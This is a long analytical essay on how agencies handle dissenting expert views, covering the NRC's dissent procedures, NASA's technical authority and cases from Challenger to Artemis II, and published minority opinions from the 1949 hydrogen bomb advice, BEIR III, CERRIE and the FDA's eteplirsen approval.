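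Surveys of the whole staff are more useful, because nearly 80 percent of employees typically answer them. In the 2015 results that Lochbaum quotes, 77 percent said it was safe to speak up at the NRC, but only 68 percent said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation. One in five had heard of someone who met a negative reaction within the past year after raising a differing view. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* cites surveys in which only 15 percent of staff said they would raise a safety concern through a differing professional opinion, and 53 percent said their co-workers would not use a non-concurrence. Some of these employees may prefer to talk to their boss, which is the first step under the rules.

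The enforcement office's study concluded that the data did not conclusively show reprisal to be pervasive, but that the perception of it might keep people silent. That seems right, and it means that strict rules against reprisal had not been enough to reassure a substantial minority of a highly educated workforce. Congress required a progress report on the agency's response, the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations*.

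### Keeping a program that might change nothing

John Harrison, a performance improvement specialist in the enforcement office, spent much of 2018 reviewing both procedures. He collected more than 400 concerns and 200 suggestions from earlier assessments, written comments and interviews with staff, managers and outsiders, including two power companies and the Union of Concerned Scientists. He sorted the concerns into 24 categories and compared them with the agency's tracking data. The data confirmed that cases were slow but could not be used to check the other concerns, because the system didn't record how independent the reviewers were, how good their reviews were or how objectors were treated.

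Most of the objectors' concerns were about effectiveness, while the managers who ruled on objections worried mainly about efficiency. Harrison called reconciling these concerns the project's biggest challenge.

The people he interviewed largely agreed that the NRC would keep the procedures even if they never changed a decision or the basis for one, because it values giving staff a formal way to express their views and get a response. Management had similarly said in its reply to the 2000 audit that the process was "about disclosure, not about consensus" and should not be judged by whether objectors were satisfied with the outcome.

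A formal dissent procedure can improve decisions even if no objection succeeds, because a manager who knows that an engineer can demand a written answer has a reason to listen to her beforehand. If managers always listened, the only objections filed would be ones that should be rejected. The written exchange is also useful later. If a valve sticks after ten years, investigators can read what the organization knew and why it went ahead. Experts who have to carry out a decision they oppose may also do it more willingly if somebody has explained it to them.

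A useless program would produce the same results. An agency that ignored every sound objection would also have files full of rejected ones, and its managers could say that the real benefits came earlier, in unrecorded conversations. Managers who would keep the program whatever it achieved also have little reason to find out whether it works. Harrison's own account of failure is stricter than his interviewees' view. He wrote that the agency must avoid two situations: an employee with a sound objection keeps quiet, or she speaks up and the process fails to change the decision or its basis. Detecting the second requires looking at outcomes, and Harrison recommended that the agency track which cases had "made a positive difference."

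He found little help at other organizations. The review compared the NRC with NASA, the air traffic arm of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the drug evaluation center of the Food and Drug Administration, and the drug company Pfizer. Most of the information came from a March 2013 consultant's report, supplemented by a later inquiry to NASA. The three government bodies measured their programs only through staff surveys. The FAA let people object formally only to management directives, and only over serious operational or legal concerns or substantive flaws in the process. NRC managers rejected any such limit on who could object or what they could object to.

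NASA, the FDA and Pfizer each had an ombudsman, a neutral official who helps the parties settle disputes, and Harrison thought adopting this idea would do more good than any other change. He traced many of the worst problems to poor interpersonal skills. That may be true, but the diagnosis is also convenient for management, since tact will not resolve an objector's complaint that the panel was biased. The FDA's experience suggested another remedy. Its survey results had improved after it made differing opinions much more visible, and Harrison recommended that the NRC likewise post the follow-up actions from every case on an internal web page.

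### Shorter deadlines in 2026

Since then, the NRC has done the most to make the process faster. Its March 2026 revision kept both procedures, but the agency now aims to finish each differing professional opinion case within 21 business days, less than a third of the time the 2023 rules gave the panel alone. The agency is under pressure to move faster in general. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months.

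Quick answers help an objector, particularly if a plant is running in the meantime, and slowness was the one fault that the agency's own data had confirmed. But the complaints about efficiency had come mainly from managers. Harrison had proposed varying the effort with the importance of the issue, so that an official could dispose of a repeated complaint quickly while a serious new one still got a full panel. A limit of about four weeks leaves much less room for that. In Peck's case the reviewers had to judge decades of licensing history and two ways of calculating how a plant responds to an earthquake, which would be very hard to do well in that time. Comparing case files from before and after March 2026 would show whether the faster replies still address the objector's reasons.

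## The case for giving objectors independent authority

Michael Peck got a written answer to his dissent, but the reactors at Diablo Canyon kept running while he waited for it. Supporters of independent authority think the right to dissent will always have this limit on its own, so they want projects to require the signature of an engineering or safety official. That official must report to someone outside the project so that the project manager can't pressure them. They must also be paid from another budget, or the manager can save money by cutting the reviewers.

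NASA adopted a version of this model after it lost two space shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, each with a crew of seven. Both times, engineers had raised the problem that destroyed the shuttle while there was still time to act on it.

### Challenger and Columbia

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA by telephone not to launch Challenger the next morning. The rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints became less springy in the cold. The engineers had no flight experience below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, and the forecast called for temperatures well below freezing overnight. NASA's booster managers challenged the advice sharply. Thiokol's managers then conferred in private, and one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The head of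 engineering changed his mind, and the company withdrew its objection.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the new recommendation to launch, so a vice president in Utah signed it instead. The NASA officials who made the final launch decision never heard about the argument. A joint leaked, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. McDonald's refusal illustrates why defenders of this model want a signature that the project can't get from somebody else.

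In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam came off Columbia's external fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. Engineers assessing the damage tried three times to get pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes, but managers did not pursue the requests. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and the managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had similarly described how O-ring damage came to seem normal before the Challenger accident. Rodney Rocha, a structural engineer, wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible." He showed it to a colleague but did not send it up the chain of command. The wing failed during reentry on February 1.

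Rocha's unsent email was much blunter than what he told managers, which shows how much candor the organization lost. In both disasters, engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when normally the project has to prove that it is safe. This was especially unfair to the Columbia engineers, who were asking for the pictures that might have given them proof.

### What the Columbia board recommended and what NASA built

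The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found what it called the vestiges of a once robust safety program at NASA, where it had expected a vigorous organization. The commission on Challenger had already criticized a "silent safety" system that lacked staff, money, independence and authority, and NASA had 17 years to fix it.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority for the shuttle. According to the text published by Spaceflight Now, only this authority could grant waivers, which permit a flight that doesn't meet a technical standard. It would also own the hazard reports, independently verify launch readiness and decide what counted as an anomaly. That last power would have mattered before the Columbia accident. When foam struck a booster on a flight in October 2002, the shuttle program chose not to class the foam loss as an in-flight anomaly,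 so the problem did not have to be resolved before the next launch. The board wanted NASA headquarters to fund the authority directly and give it no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Warwick reported.

NASA first planned to give individual engineers "technical warrants", an idea borrowed from the US Navy's submarine safety program. It later replaced the warrants with a less centralized arrangement, according to Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner (2023), in *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, a seminar at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. The agency now has separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, at levels from headquarters to individual projects.

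These officials are less independent than the board's recommendation suggests. NASA's *Technical Authority Process*, an older training document, describes cases in which the project manager must approve the engineering authority's appointment. It also allows the engineering authority to manage the project's systems engineering, but bars anyone from grading their own work. Someone in both roles will know the project well but may find it hard to oppose colleagues on a design they produced together. In 2018 an internal NASA review, the *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive*, re-examined whether the authorities needed separate funding, which the agency's rules still require.

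### How a formal dissent moves through NASA

The current procedure is in the space flight management requirements that NASA (2024) issued that December. They give a team member who has doubts about a decision three choices: agree, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and raise a formal dissent. A person who takes the last course goes through these steps:

1. **Agree the facts.** The dissenter and the other side write down what they both accept.
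2. **State the disagreement jointly.** The same document sets out each position, the reasons for it, what would follow from it and what each side recommends. Other parties that the dispute affects must concur in the text.
3. **Raise it.** The document goes to the next level of management, and the level above that receives notice. If time is short, the two sides can present the dispute together orally and do the paperwork afterwards.
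4. **Record the decision.** Management writes down its ruling and gives it to the dissenter and to the managers who had notice. The ruling becomes part of the project's record.
5. **Appeal.** A dissenter who is dissatisfied with the ruling or with the process can go up another level, and so on to the NASA administrator. The director of a NASA center can ask for a faster route to the top.

If Rocha had had this procedure in January 2003, both sides would have agreed that foam had hit the wing and that nobody knew how bad the damage was, but disagreed about whether pictures were worth the trouble. Columbia was in orbit for 16 days, long enough for an oral presentation two levels up. The managers might still have said no, but they would have had to give their weak reasons for not looking.

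According to Hyde and colleagues, technical authorities should seek out people who disagree, try to settle the matter without a formal dissent and, if that fails, guide the dissenter through the formal process. They also speak for the engineering community, which may not share their personal views. A lone engineer therefore still has to persuade someone before an independent official will withhold a signature.

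The Goddard seminar calls the procedure "data-driven" and expects the dissenter to bring a well-supported argument. That is reasonable when people disagree about what the data mean, but it is a poor fit for an engineer who objects that the data don't exist, as the Columbia engineers did.

### The launch of STS-121

The clearest test of the new system came in 2006, when NASA prepared Discovery for STS-121, the second flight after Columbia. Engineers worried about the ice-frost ramps, 37 foam-covered brackets that held pressure and power lines to the external tank. Foam from a ramp could hit the shuttle, as foam had hit Columbia. The engineers could not agree on what to do, and SpaceNews reported that the NASA administrator, Michael Griffin, settled the question himself in April. Discovery would fly with the ramps unchanged, and NASA would look for a better design to introduce within several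 flights.

The dispute came back at the flight readiness review in June. The safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and the chief engineer, Chris Scolese, both voted "no-go" and wanted NASA to redesign the ramps first. *Safety chief, top engineer discuss shuttle decision* (Harwood, 2006) reports that the official risk rating for the ramps was "probable/catastrophic" and that Griffin said he disagreed with it. Spaceflight Now reported that no shuttle had flown before with a system that NASA formally classed as an unacceptable risk.

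O'Connor and Scolese had to sign the Certificate of Flight Readiness. Both declined to concur but added handwritten notes saying they did not oppose Griffin's decision to launch (Harwood, 2006, *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew*). They considered the foam more a threat to the vehicle than to the crew. They told the Los Angeles Times that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could take refuge on the International Space Station and NASA could send a second shuttle to fetch them (*NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*). They did not appeal. An appeal would have ended with Griffin, who had made up his mind in April.

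Neither man spoke at the press briefing after the review, according to SpaceRef's *NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing (Transcript)* (2006). Two days later, NASA (2006) published their joint statement, which repeated that the agency should redesign the ramps before flying. Discovery launched on July 4 and landed safely on July 17.

The two men dissented candidly, taking the same position in the meeting, on the certificate and in public, against the head of their agency. Their dissent had a modest effect. They did not stop the launch or change its conditions, since NASA had already planned for refuge and rescue before the review. But they forced Griffin to explain why he rejected the risk rating, and they made clear that the case for flying depended on the crew's ability to survive the loss of the shuttle.

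The episode also shows that the independent signature let officials force one identifiable person to overrule them on the record, but was not really a veto. Two of the agency's most senior technical officials withheld their agreement, and the shuttle still flew. They had a good deal less power than defenders of the model sometimes suggest, though much more than Rocha had.

The safe landing is only weak evidence that O'Connor and Scolese were wrong. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose they put the chance of losing the shuttle at 1 in 20 and Griffin put it at 1 in 200. The probability of a safe flight would be 95 percent on their estimate and 99.5 percent on his. Someone who initially found the two estimates equally credible should be about 51 percent confident in Griffin's after one safe flight, and would need to see nearly 50 in a row to reach 90 percent.

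A disaster would have been much stronger evidence, because it was ten times as likely on the dissenters' estimate. But when dissenters object to a serious risk whose probability is well below 50%, most of their objections will be followed by a success, and colleagues who judge by results will gradually stop listening. It would be fairer to judge dissenters by what they knew at the time and by physical evidence from the flight, such as how much foam came off and from where.

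### Starliner

Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the space station in June 2024. Five of its thrusters failed during the approach, and it could not dock until controllers recovered four of them. NASA and Boeing then argued for weeks about whether the astronauts should come home in the capsule. In September NASA brought Starliner back empty, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

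Reporters heard rumors of formal dissents that summer. According to The Space Review, officials replied that NASA had not yet reached a view about the return, so there was nothing to dissent from. After NASA decided to bring the capsule back empty, officials said the decision had been unanimous. The program manager, Steve Stich, admitted to "some tension in the room" but would not call the debate heated.

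NASA's investigation, published in February 2026, gives a different picture. Its team interviewed 66 people, from line engineers to senior managers. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) quotes the results. Interviewees described yelling in meetings, and one called it "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in." Some thought managers at Boeing and in NASA's commercial crew program were lobbying for the capsule rather than analyzing it. Arguing against them felt like "pushing a rock uphill." Some also felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. This repeats the complaint of the Challenger and Columbia engineers, more than 20 years after the board's report.

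The two accounts could both be true, because people can vote unanimously after a bitter argument. Interviewees may also have remembered the worst meetings most clearly. But if the investigators are even roughly right, the unanimous vote was a poor indication of how freely people had spoken.

Starliner exposed a gap in the formal procedure. According to Hyde and colleagues, one condition for a formal dissent is that somebody has made a decision. For much of that summer nobody had, and managers could shape the eventual choice through the data they presented and the meetings they called. The investigators found that decision authority was unclear because NASA's crew program, its station program and Boeing had overlapping roles (findings reproduced in SpaceQ, 2026). NASA teams outside the crew program felt excluded from critical decisions. Joey Roulette reported that one interviewee said there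 was no clear path for resolving conflicts. NASA has had a written procedure for resolving them since well before 2024, so either people did not know about it or they did not think it applied.

The procedure would have been better suited to an earlier decision. NASA had seen thrusters fail on both uncrewed test flights, and it accepted the risk of more failures on the crewed flight without first establishing whether the thrusters could withstand the heat. The investigators concluded that in doing so NASA had mischaracterized the severity of the risk. NASA's technical authorities had separate reporting lines and funding throughout, but NASA now says it let its wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts influence engineering decisions. Separate reporting lines and funding evidently do not protect engineers from the influence of a goal that the whole agency shares.

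The cautious side did win the argument about the return, which counts in the system's favor. The capsule's safe landing is another reason not to judge by outcomes. A thruster on the crew module failed on the way down, and the investigators said that losing the one remaining backup would have killed a crew. Yet a crew would probably have lived, and the optimists could have claimed that events had proved them right.

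### The Artemis II heat shield

The Orion capsule's heat shield lost pieces of charred material during the uncrewed Artemis I flight around the Moon in 2022. NASA concluded that gas had built up inside the material and cracked it. The agency decided to keep the same design for Artemis II, which would carry four astronauts, and to change the reentry path. A critic quoted by Scientific American said that NASA could make a different heat shield but that using one would have delayed the program further.

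The best-known opponent was Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and NASA engineer with expertise in heat shields. He thought NASA did not fully understand the cause of the cracking. In January 2026 NASA's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, invited Camarda and other outside experts to question the agency's engineers, with two reporters present. According to Camarda's *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, Isaacman opened the meeting by saying that the decision to fly was final, and Camarda could not present his own case.

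As a former employee, Camarda was outside the formal dissent procedure, so his case provides little evidence of how well it works, but it is a useful comparison. He had no signature to withhold and no right to a joint statement of the disagreement. NASA did explain its evidence to him, which is a kind of reasoned reply. But a meeting called after the decision, at which only one side presents, is a poor substitute for a joint document, which would have shown exactly which facts he accepted and where his reasoning differed from NASA's.

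Artemis II returned safely on April 10. Fortune (2026) set the landing beside Camarda's warning that NASA was "playing Russian roulette", which invites the mistake described above, since most players survive a single round. The condition of the heat shield is better evidence. According to New Space Economy (2026), the first inspections found much less char missing than after Artemis I, and in smaller pieces, and the pattern matched the ground tests that NASA had run between the flights. That match would have been less likely if NASA had misunderstood the cause, so Camarda's position is weaker than it was in January.

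### The 2025 staff letter

In July 2025, NASA staff objected to proposed budget cuts in an open letter to the interim administrator, Sean Duffy. The signers call the letter, which appears in Stand Up for Science's *The NASA Voyager Declaration*, "our Formal Dissent." They oppose any change to technical authority made for reasons other than safety and mission assurance, and say that a "culture of organizational silence" had taken hold over the previous six months. The letter had 287 signers, all current or former employees, and 156 of them withheld their names, according to Jalopnik's *NASA Employees Know They Can Only Save Themselves From A Trump-Forced Turndown*.

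The letter uses the procedure's name but could not have followed the procedure. Nobody agreed on a set of facts with the other side, and an anonymous signer cannot approve a joint memorandum or appeal a ruling. In form it is closer to the State Department's mass dissent messages. Still, more than half the signers hid their names, which is evidence about the climate they described, even if people who sign protest letters are not typical of the staff. NASA's outside safety advisers later gave the concern some support. According to NASA's summary, their report on 2025 listed technical authority, workforce and budgets among the agency's biggest challenges.

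### What critics of a veto say

Some people think having the power to stop a project makes experts slower to object. Raising a doubt in a meeting is easy, but starting a formal procedure that may reach the head of the agency is a serious step. NASA told its staff in an old training slide that "A Dissenting Opinion is a big deal!" People may therefore save the formal route for the worst cases and leave lesser doubts unresolved.

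Some evidence for this comes from NASA's own engineers. Hyde and colleagues use the word "churn" for disputes that drag on outside the procedure. They say this happens most often when a project has accepted a risk and people still strongly disagree, but nobody files a dissent to force a resolution. They also mention people who hold up decisions by threatening to file. These are the impressions of three experienced officials, not counts, and they don't show that the same people would have spoken up sooner under a weaker procedure, since fear of reprisal would produce the same silence. However, STS-121 does suggest that objectors may be less candid when they have more power. O'Connor and Scolese could write "no-go" knowing that Griffin would take responsibility for flying. They might have found that harder if their refusal alone could have grounded the shuttle.

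Critics also worry that a separate safety signature lets the project manager feel less responsible for safety. The manager can point to the authority's approval if something goes wrong, and if several bodies share the decision, each can assume that another has checked. The confusion over who was to decide about the Starliner crew's return fits this worry. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's safety panel, said that formally declaring a mishap or close call after docking would have made this much clearer.

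STS-121 is the better model on this point. The project had to make its case, the independent officials said no in writing, and one named person overruled them and gave his reasons. If Discovery had been lost, it would have been clear who had accepted the risk.

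## The case for publishing minority opinions

Unlike O'Connor and Scolese, who had a certificate to sign before Discovery could fly, members of an advisory committee usually have no signature to withhold, because the committee only writes a report and someone else decides. Defenders of published minority opinions argue that the decision-maker needs to know which experts disagreed and why. If six out of ten experts support an estimate and the report gives only the estimate, a minister may think the science is settled. Publication also pushes both sides to argue more carefully, because dissenters have to give reasons that other specialists can check, and the majority knows that readers will compare its reasoning with the dissenters'.

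### The hydrogen bomb advice of 1949

In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to start an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Eight of the nine advisers met under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought that the bomb had a better than even chance of working within five years and that its power would have no natural limit. All eight opposed the all-out effort. They disagreed about how firmly the United States should commit to not building the bomb, and each group signed a separate annex.

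Oppenheimer and five others wanted an unqualified commitment not to develop the Super, a hydrogen bomb. They argued that the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviet Union built and used one. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed the minority annex, which called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted President Truman to say that starting such a program was wrong and to invite other countries to join a pledge against it. They thought American instruments would probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge.

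The annexes let a reader check other people's summaries of them. In the main report, Oppenheimer wrote that some members wanted the commitment to depend on the Soviet response. The five commissioners likewise told Truman in a November memorandum, printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs* (Lilienthal, 1949), that two advisers would renounce the bomb only if the Soviet Union did too. But Fermi and Rabi's annex does not state that condition, or say what the United States should do if the Soviet Union refused. They may have been more explicit in the meeting. Even so, someone who read only the summaries would think they were more willing to build the bomb than their annex suggests.

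The commissioners were divided as well. Three advised against the bomb, while Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly and, if that failed and the military agreed, start a program to build it. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) announced on January 31 that work would continue on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. In a letter to the commission's chairman that day, catalogued as *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), he asked that officials release no further information about the weapon without his approval.

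Truman rejected both the majority and minority opinions on the hydrogen bomb and publicly answered neither. The commissioners had unanimously told him that public discussion was inescapable and desirable, but the government kept the annexes containing these opinions secret until 1974. After their release, Herbert York judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advisers had been basically correct.

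By that time the majority annex had damaged one of its signers. At his security hearing in 1954, Oppenheimer testified that the advisers had told the commission their opposition could not be unqualified and permanent. A transcript in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* shows the government's lawyer responding by quoting the statement Oppenheimer had signed, that a super bomb "should never be produced." A signed opinion is good evidence of what a person was willing to state at the time, but if it stays secret, the officials who hold it can choose when to use it against the signer.

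### BEIR III and the shape of a curve

In 1976 the US Environmental Protection Agency asked the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the National Academy of Sciences, to update its estimates of the harm from low doses of radiation. The council released a report in May 1979, then stopped distributing it because many members of the committee that wrote it thought the cancer chapter left out part of the range of opinion. A subgroup rewrote the chapter, and the council published the revised report in 1980 as *The Effects on Populations of Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation*, usually called BEIR III after the committee's initials. The Academy's president, Philip Handler, wrote that the Academy had accepted the delay to avoid giving "the false impression of a clear consensus where none exists."

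The committee had good data on high doses of radiation, much of it from survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but very little on low doses. It therefore had to estimate the low-dose risk from the high-dose data by choosing a dose-response curve, a formula relating the dose to the number of extra cancers.

The committee's chairman, Edward Radford, favored a straight line, *E = aD*, on which a tenth of the dose does a tenth of the harm. One would expect this if a single small injury to a cell's DNA can start a cancer. Harald Rossi, a radiation physicist, favored a pure quadratic curve, *E = bD²*, on which a tenth of the dose does a hundredth of the harm. This fits a theory in which two injuries have to occur close together. Many other members preferred a mixture, *E = aD + bD²*, which is nearly straight at low doses and bends upward at high ones.

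The committee's formula for leukemia in men shows how much the choice of curve affects estimates at low doses. It gives 1.37*D* + 0.0117*D²* extra cases a year per million men, where *D* is the dose in rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. At 100 rads, that is 254 cases. If all three curves pass through that point, so that they fit the high-dose evidence equally well, they give roughly 25, 15 and 2.5 cases at 10 rads, which is about a century's worth of natural background radiation.

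The last column of the table gives the committee's estimates for all cancers if a million people each received a single dose of 10 rads. The figures for the mixed curve are approximate, because the committee stated them as an increase of 0.5 to 1.4 percent in cancer deaths.

| Curve | Supporters | Extra leukemia cases at 10 rads, if the curves agree at 100 | Extra cancer deaths per million people |
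|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Radford | 25 | 1,670–5,010 |
| Mixed | Many committee members | 15 | about 800–2,200 |
| Pure quadratic | Rossi | 2.5 | 100–280 |

The range within each row comes from a separate uncertainty about how the extra risk changes as exposed people age. The three rows together span a factor of fifty, but an official who saw only the middle row would think the experts agreed to within a factor of three.

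The main report included results for the straight line and the quadratic curve as upper and lower limits. The minority opinions showed that qualified people favored those limits, and gave their reasons. Radford objected that the committee had based the shape of its curve on leukemia, which behaves differently from most other cancers, and had neglected studies outside Japan that fitted a straight line. Rossi warned that overestimating the risk could also do serious harm by distorting energy policy and medical practice.

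Radford also criticized one of Rossi's graphs because it had not been corrected for age and included years too early for most radiation-induced cancers to appear. Jacob Fabrikant, who led discussions of the rewritten chapter, said in *The BEIR-III Report and Its Implications for Radiation Protection and Public Health* (1980) that the members accepted the same data but disagreed about assumptions and interpretation.

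Handler sensibly told the EPA that it could use the straight line if it wanted to be cautious and the mixed curve if it wanted the scientists' best judgment. Later evidence has supported Radford more than Rossi. According to the physicist Jan Beyea, fits to the data on bomb survivors support a straight line even below about 10 rads, and the scientific establishment in the United States accepts it down to zero, though with "spirited dissent." In 1980 the majority thought the straight line probably overestimated the risk of most cancers.

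### The minority report that CERRIE left out

In 2001, Britain's environment minister, Michael Meacher, set up a committee of people who already disagreed. The Committee Examining Radiation Risks of Internal Emitters (CERRIE) was to consider whether standard models underestimated the danger of radioactive material inside the body. Its members came from British Nuclear Fuels, Greenpeace, the National Radiological Protection Board and several universities, and also included two campaigners, Richard Bramhall and Chris Busby (Hansard, 2002). The majority came to accept that some estimates could be ten times too high or too low. Bramhall's group, the Low Level Radiation Campaign, put the underestimate at 100 to 1,000 times in its *Minority Report of CERRIE* (2004).

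The committee at first agreed to include a dissenting statement by the two men. Nuclear Engineering International reported that after three months of negotiation over the wording, the dissenters told their colleagues to accept the latest draft or nothing. *Government gags experts over nuclear plant risks* (Gould and Leake, 2004) reported that government lawyers warned all 12 members they could be sued for defamation if they included the statement. The committee left it out, explaining that the drafts did not identify the reasons for the disagreement, that scientists should not help to publish factual errors, and that some members feared exposing their employers to legal claims.

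Bramhall and Busby withdrew their support for the official report and published their own, *CERRIE Minority Report 2004* (Bramhall, Busby and Dorfman, 2004), weeks before the official one appeared in October. The exclusion probably brought them more attention than an appendix would have. The Independent reported that Meacher, by then out of office, had publicly accused the government's lawyers of trying to suppress the pair's views. In Ireland, across the sea from the Sellafield nuclear site, a minister told parliament he had asked the country's radiation regulator to examine the minority report as well (Oireachtas, 2004).

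The official report stated repeatedly that two members held a view the others rejected. It also recorded a more even division over new findings about how radiation affects cells, such as damage in cells that the radiation had not hit. Almost half the committee thought these findings had immediate implications for safety standards. Newspaper readers who followed the quarrel would have had little idea that this second disagreement existed.

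The official report was weaker on the reasons for disagreement, as Meacher complained in his foreword to the minority report. CERRIE's parent body, the Committee on Medical Aspects of Radiation in the Environment (COMARE), largely blamed the dissenters for writing a long separate document when they could have added their reasons point by point. But COMARE also conceded in its *Ninth Report* (2004) that the official text "does not always clearly set out the reasons for lack of consensus." This criticism is probably right, since the two sides agreed on little else.

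COMARE also asked for tests of the claim that the models were wrong by a factor of 100 or more. One analysis compared bomb survivors with three groups who had taken in radioactive material: workers at Sellafield, workers at Mayak in Russia, and villagers on the Techa River downstream of Mayak. The central estimates of these groups' leukemia risk ranged from 0.3 to 4.8 times that of the bomb survivors, with an upper limit of about 14 times.

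A second calculation started from the standard models, which attribute about 16 percent of fatal childhood leukemia and related lymphoma near Sellafield to natural sources of densely ionizing radiation, mainly alpha particles. That share cannot exceed 100 percent, so the models could underestimate the risk from this radiation by a factor of about six at most. Both arguments, which were prompted by the dissent, rely on uncertain dose estimates, but together they make an error of several hundred times very unlikely.

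### What the rules should settle in advance

The two committees differed mainly in who took responsibility for a minority opinion. BEIR III carries a notice that dissenting statements were not reviewed or edited and that the Academy does not endorse them. CERRIE's members had no such rule, and they treated every error in the statement as their own. A rule like the Academy's would have removed that objection to publishing it. The threat of a defamation suit would have remained, since a disclaimer does not always protect a publisher, but a lawyer could have asked for the removal of particular sentences without judging the science.

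The Academies still let members who cannot accept a report attach a dissent. Under Britain's code of practice, scientific advisory committees should report significant differences of opinion and not force unanimity. That gives a dissenter less control, because the committee can describe the difference in its own words. COMARE also cites government guidelines requiring chairs to take account of views, some of them extreme, that no member holds. This requirement gets outside views a hearing, but it doesn't cover what a committee should print when a member refuses to sign.

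COMARE thought CERRIE's task had been a mistake. COMARE's chairman had earlier run a successful exercise for Britain's Food Standards Agency that brought industry and environmental groups together only to identify their disagreements and the research that would resolve them. CERRIE's members were supposed to do the same and also reach a consensus, which gave each faction a reason to fight over every sentence.

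Some bodies have not decided how to handle minority opinions. In the Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 4* (2004), a Senate committee noted that it was unclear how the country's biosecurity agency treated them on panels that assess the risks of imported food. In a case about bananas, the agency had badly wanted a unanimous report. A dissenter on such a panel has to negotiate the right to dissent while also arguing for the dissenting view.

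### Drug reviewers on the record

Publishing minority opinions is routine in European drug regulation. European Union law requires the scientific committees of the European Medicines Agency to seek consensus. If a committee cannot reach it, its opinion must contain the majority's position and any divergent positions, with the grounds for each. The agency publishes the divergent positions with its assessment of the drug, so a doctor can see when some members thought a drug's benefits did not outweigh its risks, and why.

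When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a new drug, it has to publish a summary of its review, including disagreements within the review team and how the agency resolved them. The summary for eteplirsen, approved in 2016, is unusually frank about such disagreements.

Eteplirsen, made by Sarepta Therapeutics, treats some boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal disease in which the muscles lack a protein called dystrophin. The main evidence for the drug was a trial with 12 boys, two of whom were left out of the final analysis, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta’s Exondys 51 Saga Continues as More Details About FDA’s Criticism Uncovered*. The FDA can grant accelerated approval if a drug changes a biological marker enough that a benefit is reasonably likely, and the company must then confirm the benefit in a further trial. The dispute was therefore about whether eteplirsen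 produced enough dystrophin. According to the drug's label, dystrophin averaged 0.16 percent of the normal level before treatment and 0.44 percent after 48 weeks.

In April 2016, outside advisers voted against approving the drug Exondys 51. According to Pink Sheet's *Exondys 51 Clinical Development Timeline* (2016), Janet Woodcock, the head of the FDA's drug center, completed a memo granting approval on July 14. Two days later Ellis Unger, who ran the office above the review team, completed a memo recommending refusal.

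On July 18, Unger appealed Woodcock's decision in the 27-page *Agency Scientific Dispute* (2016). Unger wrote that five FDA offices believed the company had provided no evidence that the drug worked at the dose studied, though one office had said so only orally (quoted by RAPS, a news service for regulatory specialists).

The appeal was also about process. Unger pointed out that Woodcock had met patient groups between six and 12 times very early in the review. Some senior staff thought her involvement had chilled scientific debate inside the drug center, according to BioPharma Dive. Woodcock defended her decision by saying that the disease kills children, who had no other treatment, and that the drug had been relatively safe. She also complained that the FDA had never issued clear guidance on how large an effect was enough, as Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval After Eteplirsen* reports.

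In August 2016, the FDA's acting chief scientist, Luciana Borio, sent Commissioner Robert Califf a memo on the appeal (*Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen*). When Califf circulated a draft decision supporting approval, Borio objected that it played down how "miniscule" the amount of dystrophin was. Unger questioned whether Woodcock had considered all the relevant evidence (Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*). Califf deferred to Woodcock, and the FDA approved eteplirsen on September 19 on condition that Sarepta run a new trial. Califf also called for the retraction of a 2013 paper on the drug (BioSpace's *Saga Continues for Sarepta as FDA Head Calls for Retraction of 'Misleading'*).

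The objectors were candid, and the two people who overruled them gave reasoned replies. The published file was also useful to people who made later decisions. Washington State's Health Care Authority, which buys health coverage for public programs, posted a copy on its website. An insurer that knew only about the FDA's approval of eteplirsen would have thought the evidence much stronger than most of the agency's own reviewers did.

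Unger kept his job and went on criticizing the decision. At a public panel in New York, his answer to whether it would set a precedent was "We hope not" (Citeline's *FDA’s Unger On Exondys Approval As Precedent*). It did set one, and Sarepta next sought approval for golodirsen, a similar drug, based on the same marker. Unger opposed that too, this time citing risks of infection and kidney damage. Citeline's *With Sarepta’s Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs* reports that another senior official, Peter Stein, granted the company's appeal but noted that Sarepta had not carried out the promised eteplirsen trial on time.

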